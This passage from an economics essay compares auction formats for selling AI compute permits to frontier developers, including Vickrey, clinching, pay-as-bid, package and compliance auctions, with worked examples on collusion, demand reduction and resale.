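Suppose a government sold permits for another million H100-equivalents to the five developers, which had about 6.1 million at the end of 2025. If it limited each award to 35 percent of the sale, OpenAI could buy 350,000. If it limited each developer's holdings to 25 percent of the new total, OpenAI could buy only about 39,000, while Anthropic could buy almost 600,000. Public estimates wouldn't be accurate enough to enforce the second limit. The low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is about 1.25 million, which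 would let it buy 530,000, while the high end would put it over the limit before the auction began.

A limit on holdings also stops a developer from getting more chips when it has the best use for them. Applying the Department of Justice's presumption to compute may be too harsh on AI leaders, because Anthropic, for example, was rationing its customers' use before it rented Colossus 1. A government could exempt developers that show their existing chips are busy with valuable work, but officials would then have to judge what counts as valuable.

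Use-it-or-lose-it rules need less judgment. FCC licenses come with construction deadlines, and a permit could expire in the same way if its owner hadn't installed the chips within a year. The government could then sell it again. Computing time would need a different rule, because nobody can resell last week's hours. The buyer might have to release time a month in advance if it didn't plan to use it.

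These rules would stop a developer from buying permits and leaving them unused, but A could still use its third block for work worth $50 million when B could have done work worth $75 million. A could also keep chips busy with experiments it didn't much need. If the cap existed for safety, pushing developers to use every permit would work against its purpose, since an unused permit harms only the rival that wanted it.

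Under any of these rules, the government would find it difficult to decide which company to count chips toward. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceX, but Anthropic uses it. If the government counted chips by owner, Anthropic would appear to have almost none because it rents nearly all its compute. If it counted them by user, SpaceX would appear to have given up a site that it can take back on three months' notice. The government might have to count the same chips toward both the owner's limit and the user's.

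Investments between companies make this harder still. The Treasury requires an investment adviser to combine all the competitive bids and positions it controls. Google has invested in Anthropic but doesn't control it, so the two might count as separate bidders under a similar rule, even though together they had 45 percent of the five developers' compute.

The Treasury also treats customers as separate bidders, which Salomon exploited. A developer could similarly bid through a cloud company, or finance a startup and rent the startup's chips. In an American spectrum auction that began in 2000, AT&T Wireless backed Alaska Native Wireless, which could bid for licenses that large carriers weren't allowed to buy. Other small companies that had bought reserved licenses met their construction deadlines early and then sold out to large carriers. A compute seller would have to apply its limits to later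 sales and long rentals as well as to the auction.

### What a truthful bid leaves out

Even without foreclosure, a developer's use value isn't the same as the value to society. Suppose $50 million of the $75 million that B would earn from its second block came from customers who would otherwise have bought much the same service from A. Most of B's gain would then come at A's expense, and the block would add only $25 million of new value. A's less profitable use, worth $50 million, might be more valuable to society if it served new customers. The seller can't learn this even from truthful bids.

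High bids may also reflect the profits a company expects from weak competition. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that a monopoly earns more than several competitors would combined, so selling to one company can raise the most money while leaving customers worse off. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, make the same point about mobile phone licenses and criticize judging auctions by their revenue. In the four-block example, A's foreclosure bid raises the seller's revenue from $240 million to $300 million. A government that planned to pay out permit revenue as a dividend might be tempted to overlook such bids.

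Bids also leave out most of the harm that a developer might do to other people. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, as much as the highest bid in the four-block example. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its owners' expected loss is at most $5 million, and a truthful bid would ignore the other $95 million. The developer might also not believe that the risk exists, in which case its bid would leave out the $5 million too.

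Research that makes AI safer has the opposite problem. If a developer publishes the results, other companies and the public get much of the benefit, but their benefit doesn't increase what the developer can pay for compute. The developer could bid truthfully and lose the block to a company with a more profitable and more dangerous plan.

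## Auction rules that could make bids more truthful

In the four-block example, developer A holds back because winning a third block raises the price of its first two. A seller could remove that incentive by changing what winners pay.

### Vickrey payments

In a Vickrey auction, the highest bids win, but a developer that wins three blocks pays the sum of the three highest losing bids made by other bidders. With truthful bids, A wins three blocks and B wins one. The highest losing bids from A's rivals are B's $75 million bid and two of the outside buyers' $60 million bids, so A pays $195 million. The highest losing bid from B's rivals is A's $70 million bid, so B pays $70 million. The seller collects $265 million, compared with $300 million under uniform pricing with truthful bids and $240 million under uniform pricing once A cuts its demand.

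Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same rule another way in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. A bidder's third unit costs the price that would have cleared the market if the bidder had asked for only three, and its other units are priced the same way. The market would have cleared at $60 million if A had asked for one or two blocks, and at $75 million if it had asked for three. A therefore pays $60 million for each of its first two blocks without having to give up the third to get that price. The third block costs $75 million and is worth $80 million to A, so A buys it and gains $75 million in total, compared with $70 million if it had bid for only two. A fourth block would cost another $95 million and is worth only $70 million to A.

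A's bids determine how many blocks it wins, but only other companies' bids determine what it pays for them. A therefore can't do better than to bid its true values, whatever B does. This remains true if the seller limits how many blocks each company can win. With a limit of two, A and B would both win two, pay $120 million and have no reason to shade their bids.

Ausubel and Milgrom also show that, under weak assumptions, the Vickrey payment rule is the only one that makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, always gives the goods to the bidders that value them most, and charges losers nothing. A seller that uses a different rule has to give up at least one of these properties.

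### Why Vickrey auctions are rare

Sellers almost never use Vickrey's rule for many units, partly because it looks unfair. A pays an average of $65 million per block and B pays $70 million, so the larger company gets the lower price. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, two bidders each offer 12 for one of two identical items, but one pays 8 and the other pays 1, only because their rivals offered different amounts for a second item.

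The rule is also weak against collusion. Suppose there are no outside buyers, and A and B each bid $100 million per block for two blocks and nothing for more, as they did earlier to get four free blocks. They pay nothing under Vickrey pricing either, and neither can gain by switching to truthful bids. If A did switch, it would still get its two blocks for free, but B would pay $150 million, the sum of A's losing bids of $80 million and $70 million.

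A developer could use this to drain a rival's budget. In the original example, A could raise its third and fourth bids to $90 million. Its own bill wouldn't change, but B would pay $90 million instead of $70 million. A's only risk is misjudging B's bid and winning a fourth block it doesn't want.

Vickrey pricing makes it cheaper to keep compute from a rival. When A's third block was worth only $50 million in use, taking it added $105 million to A's bill under uniform pricing, so A would take it only if B having a second block would cut A's profit by more than $55 million. Under Vickrey pricing the third block adds $75 million, so any loss above $25 million is enough. Vickrey pricing removes A's incentive to cut demand, which had given B some protection.

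Revenue in a Vickrey auction can fall to zero if some bidders need several units together. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine a sale of two spectrum licenses. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair but nothing for a single license, and two others will each pay $2 billion for one. The two single-license bidders win and pay nothing, because neither reduces the value available to the others. If either had stayed away, the remaining bidders could have gotten at most $2 billion of value from the licenses, and the other winner already gets that much. If one of the winners dropped out, revenue would rise from zero to $2 billion.

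Even bidders that ought to lose can exploit this. If the two small bidders valued a license at only $500 million each, they could both bid $2 billion, win, and pay nothing. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names, so the seller would have to know who controls each bidder. That would be hard to determine when AI developers own parts of one another or bid through cloud companies.

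These revenue and false-name problems can't arise if every bidder treats the units as substitutes, as A and B do. But even one bidder with a minimum requirement makes them possible.

A private exchange, where many chip owners sell to many developers, would also need a subsidy if it used Vickrey's rule for both sides. Vickrey pointed out in 1961 that the market operator would then pay sellers more than it collects from buyers.

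### The clinching auction

Ausubel's *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* describes an auction with a rising price that produces the same payments. The auctioneer calls a price and each bidder says how many units it wants, a number it can later reduce but not increase. Whenever a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are for sale, the bidder "clinches" the difference and buys those units at the current price.

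| Price ($m) | A wants | B wants | Outside buyers want | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 4 | 2 or more | Any number | Nobody clinches a block |
| Just above 60 | 4 | 2 | 0 | A clinches two blocks at $60 million |
| 70 | 3 | 2 | 0 | B clinches one block at $70 million |
| 75 | 3 | 1 | 0 | A clinches a third block at $75 million and the sale ends |

A again pays $195 million and B pays $70 million. Just after the price passes $70 million, A could end the sale by asking for only two blocks, but it has already bought those two at $60 million each, so it would save nothing on them and lose a $5 million gain on the third.

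A rising price also lets A keep more of its plans private. The seller learns that A's first two blocks are worth at least $75 million each, but not that they are worth $100 million and $90 million. Ausubel gives the example of a spectrum license worth $1 billion to the winner and $100 million to the next bidder. In a sealed auction, newspapers could report that the government had sold it for a tenth of its value. The seller might also be tempted to submit a false bid of $997 million after seeing the real ones.

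A limited budget causes less trouble too. Suppose A can spend at most $200 million. In the clinching auction, it can bid truthfully and pay $195 million for three blocks. In the sealed version, it can win three only by bidding more than $75 million for each, which could leave it with a bill of over $225 million if its rivals bid more than it expected. (With the $180 million limit from the earlier example, A would win two blocks either way.)

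Budgets can still discourage truthful bidding, because a developer might bid for units it doesn't want in order to use up a rival's money. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* (2011) cites a proof by Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan that if budgets are private, no deterministic auction of many units can always be truthful and also maximize total value.

Ausubel considers versions in which bidders see every bid, only the total demand, or only whether the sale is still open. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium in all of them if each developer knows its own values. Hiding the bids would make it harder for developers to signal how they want to divide the supply, a common worry about rising-price auctions. Klemperer considers adding a sealed-bid round at the end of such auctions. Neither change would stop A and B from each asking for two blocks at the opening price if they already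 expected to split the supply.

Bidders who are unsure what compute is worth can learn something by watching rivals drop out. Ausubel compares the clinching auction with the sealed Vickrey auction in a model with similar bidders whose values depend partly on one another's information. In this model, the clinching auction raises more money if the purchase limit divides evenly into the supply, and otherwise it allocates the units more efficiently. Ausubel later extended the method to several goods with separate prices, which might suit a sale of different chip types.

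In Kagel and Levin's experiments, though, a rising-price Vickrey auction raised less money than a sealed uniform-price one.

### Pay-as-bid

If A and B bid truthfully in a pay-as-bid auction, they would pay $365 million for blocks worth $365 million to them and gain nothing. To gain anything, each has to bid less than the blocks are worth to it and guess how low it can bid and still win.

A also still has a reason to cut its demand. If B bid truthfully, A could win three blocks by bidding just over $75 million for each and gain about $45 million, or win two by bidding just over $60 million for each and gain about $70 million.

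Pay-as-bid bidders shade differently, however. Ausubel and colleagues find that they shade their first unit the most, because they pay whatever they bid for it, even if the clearing price is much lower. Their bids therefore fall more slowly from one unit to the next than their values do, whereas bids in uniform-price auctions fall faster. Either pattern can give units to bidders who value them less than others do.

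Ausubel and colleagues also calculate average revenue when two bidders compete for two units and each bidder values both units equally.

| Possible values of the two bidders | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price, low-price equilibrium | Uniform price, truthful equilibrium | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–100 and $0–100 | $66.67 | $0 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| $0–66.67 and $0–133.33 | $61.19 | $0 | $55.56 | $55.56 |
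| $0–80 and $40–80 | $61.99 | $0 | $73.33 | $73.33 |

No auction format raises the most money in every case. But in a uniform-price auction, the seller could receive the revenue in either the third or the fourth column, and the bidders' values don't determine which.

That unpredictability may be the best argument for pay-as-bid. In *A Case for Pay-as-Bid Auctions*, Pycia and Woodward (2026) prove that when bidders share the same information, pay-as-bid has only one equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies that don't involve bidding at random. They also find that it raises at least as much revenue as a uniform price. It often raises more, even against the best-designed uniform-price auction, according to the University of Zurich's *A New Look at How Governments Should Sell Their Debt*. These results favor pay-as-bid more strongly than VoxEU did when it described the two formats as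 tied.

Pycia and Woodward add that a pay-as-bid seller does best by announcing a fixed supply in advance, while a uniform-price seller can benefit from keeping bidders uncertain about the supply. A government with a public cap on compute would probably have to announce the supply, which is a point in favor of pay-as-bid.

Pay-as-bid also makes it costly to scare off a rival with high bids, but it doesn't rule out collusion. *Do pay-as-bid auctions favor collusion?* examines Germany's market for reserve power, generating capacity that grid operators keep on standby. It attributes a rise in prices to the two largest firms' abuse of the pay-as-bid rule. The auctions were frequent, and the buyers couldn't do without the largest suppliers. Regular sales of compute to a few developers would have a similar structure, except that the buyers would hold the market power.

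### Bids for whole clusters

None of these payment rules by itself helps developer D, which can't use fewer than three blocks. If the seller accepts package bids, D can truthfully offer $246 million for three blocks and nothing for fewer. Giving A three blocks and B one creates $365 million of value, while giving D three and A one would create $346 million. So D loses, but it pays nothing and isn't left with a block it can't use.

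However, no single price per block produces this result. A wants a third block only at $80 million or less, while D drops out only at $82 million or more. Just below $82 million, A wants two blocks, B wants one and D wants three, for a total of six when only four are available. Just above $82 million, D wants none, so one block goes unsold.

The auctioneer can still use Vickrey pricing to calculate what each winner owes. D's losing bid raises A's bill from $195 million to $246 million and B's from $70 million to $76 million. But there is no longer a single public price for a block of compute. *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* (2022) explains that full efficiency in such markets can require different prices for different bidders and packages. In practice, a bidder would learn little from those prices except whether it had won.

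In *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets*, Milgrom and Watt (2025) propose a compromise in which buyers pay a fixed percentage more than sellers receive. Such prices exist even when ordinary clearing prices don't, and the market operator doesn't run a deficit. But truthful bidding is optimal only in the limit as the market grows, so the mechanism may not help much with five large developers.

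Package bids can also put small bidders at a disadvantage. Baranov (2011) describes a free-rider problem when several of them have to outbid a larger rival together. Suppose D bids $246 million for all three blocks in a sale, and three startups each value one block at $90 million, for a total of $270 million. If each startup bids only $80 million and hopes the others will bid more, their bids total $240 million and D wins.

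*Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) proposes a rising-price auction that avoids the very low revenue of Vickrey pricing. If bidders bid straightforwardly, no group of losers could have offered the seller a better deal. In the two-license example, the auction would raise $2 billion instead of nothing. However, the two winners must split the $2 billion bill, so each has a reason to bid less and leave more of it to the other.

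The seller would also have to define the units in a package. According to Upstarts Media, Auctionomics spent a lot of time on this because buyers of computing time think in tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while sellers think in clusters and hours. Milgrom wouldn't explain the building block the company chose. A government would have to publish its own definition, and developers with different chips and software would presumably lobby over it.

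### A reserved share for small buyers

A startup or university that needs a few hundred chips may have nobody who can plan a bid. A government could let small buyers use something like the Treasury's noncompetitive bids, in which the bidder states only an amount.

The Treasury's $10 million limit on noncompetitive bids would be much too tight for compute. It is about 0.014 percent of a $69 billion offering, and the same share of a million H100-equivalents is about 145 chips. A higher limit would be more useful, but it would also give large developers more reason to apply through small companies they control.

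The effect on large bidders depends on who uses the reserved share. In the earlier straight-line example, five equal developers pay about $47 million per block. If universities that wouldn't otherwise have bid take 10 percent of the supply, the price rises to $52 million. Most of the increase comes from scarcity. The rest comes from the developers shading their bids by $12 million instead of $13.3 million, because each is buying less.

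The result is worse if the reserved share attracts small buyers that would have bid competitively. In the earlier version with five unequal developers, outside buyers with half of total demand kept the price at about $57.5 million. If they all switched to noncompetitive bids and took half the supply, the price would fall to about $44 million. They would still buy as much, but they would no longer compete with the developers when the price fell.

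An open-ended share would at least make the supply for large bidders uncertain, and so make very low prices harder to sustain. A fixed share wouldn't, because developers could subtract it from the total supply. But an open-ended share would need a ceiling to leave enough competitive bids to set a sensible price.

Small buyers would also take more risk than they do in a Treasury auction, because the price would be harder to predict. A university that asked for 500 chips might find that the price was twice its budget. The seller could let the university state a maximum price, and could drop the request if the auction price was higher. The university could state its maximum truthfully as long as that figure never influenced the price.

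Charging small buyers less than the auction price would help them more, but they could then profit by reselling to a large developer. The seller would have to ban or restrict resale of the discounted compute.

### Resale

Resale can correct some of the misallocation caused by demand reduction. After A cuts its demand in the four-block example, B has a second block that is worth $75 million to B and $80 million to A. If A buys it for $77 million, both gain and the block goes to the developer that values it more.

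But if A expects this trade, it has even more reason to hold back in the auction. It gains $73 million in total, $70 million from buying two blocks at $60 million each and $3 million from the later purchase, compared with $45 million from bidding truthfully under uniform pricing. The seller still gets only $240 million.

The trade may also fail. B doesn't know that A would pay at most $80 million, so it might hold out for $90 million. If the seller published A's truthful bids, B would know how much to ask for. A would then have a reason to hide its value even in a Vickrey auction. The clinching auction reveals less, though B would still learn that A wanted a third block at $75 million.

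When permits can be resold in an active market with many traders, bids reflect the expected market price and show very little about what each company could do with the compute. Suppose everyone expects permits to trade at $20,000 the day after the auction. A developer that could earn $30,000 with a permit has no reason to bid more than $20,000, because it could buy one then for that price. A trader with no use for a permit would bid almost as much.

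This may not matter if the permits end up with the right companies. Ausubel and Milgrom cite an argument that if resale realized every possible gain from trade, a seller should focus only on efficiency, because an inefficient allocation would let resellers collect money that could have gone to the seller. Resale of frontier compute would fall far short of that, because a few developers would do most of the trading and some might refuse to sell to a rival at any ordinary price.

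### An auction for compliance

In all these formats, bidders state how much money they will pay. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an auction in which developers compete on how well their models comply with a regulator's standards. Bornstein and Bedi, who both worked on the paper, also proposed the cap-and-trade system for AI described earlier.

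The regulator first sets a minimum compliance score. Developers decide how much to spend on meeting it and submit their models. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum and lets developers deploy the rest. It then pairs the accepted models at random, and the higher-scoring model in each pair wins an additional reward, such as a tax credit or faster future approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because losers can't get their spending back.

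With only a minimum score, a developer has no reason to spend more than the minimum costs. The additional reward changes this. If *p* is the cost of meeting the minimum, *v* is what the reward is worth to a developer, and F(*z*) is the chance that a rival values it at less than *z*, the best amount to spend is

b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z)dz

If a rival is equally likely to value the reward at any amount between $0 and $100 million, a developer that values it at $80 million spends $32 million more than the minimum, and one that values it at $20 million spends $2 million more. Neither bids truthfully, since both spend much less than the reward is worth to them. But the developer that values the reward more also produces the more compliant model.

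In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, their auction raises participation by up to 15 percent and spending on compliance by up to 20 percent compared with a simple minimum standard. The simulated developers follow the bidding formula and have values drawn from assumed distributions, so the results are weak evidence of how real companies would respond.

The model also assumes that the regulator can reduce compliance to one score and that a higher score always costs more. In a small test of the second assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with different shares of a minority group. As the share rose from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unfairness fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable support for the assumption for one kind of fairness, but a developer might raise a broader safety score cheaply by training its model to pass the test. Rivals could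 also agree to do only the minimum.

Their auction doesn't allocate compute, but a government could make compute permits the reward. Developers would then win permits by making safer models, and even the losers' spending on safety would do some good. This would address part of what money bids leave out, because a developer with a profitable but dangerous plan couldn't simply outbid a safer one. A rich developer would still have an advantage, since it could spend more on compliance. The permits also might not go to the developer with the most valuable use for them, and the government would give up the revenue from selling them.

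### The formats compared

The revenue figures in the table are for the four-block example.

| Format | Truthful bidding | Revenue | Simplicity | Minimum cluster sizes | Resistance to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price, highest losing bid | Only for small bidders | $300 million if truthful, $240 million after A cuts demand | High | Poor | Weak |
| Sealed Vickrey | Yes, unless budgets or rivals' purchases matter | $265 million, but can be zero when some bidders need packages | Low | Good with package bids | Weak, especially against false names |
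| Clinching | Same as Vickrey, but handles some budgets better | $265 million | Medium | Poor | Weak, though hiding bids helps |
| Pay-as-bid | No | Often at least as high as a single price | Easy rules, difficult bidding | Poor | Mixed evidence |
| Ascending package auction | Not always | Avoids Vickrey's very low revenue | Low | Good | Better than Vickrey against false names |
| Compliance auction | No, but spending rises with the value of the reward | None from bids, which pay for compliance | Medium | Depends on the reward | Weak if developers agree to do the minimum |
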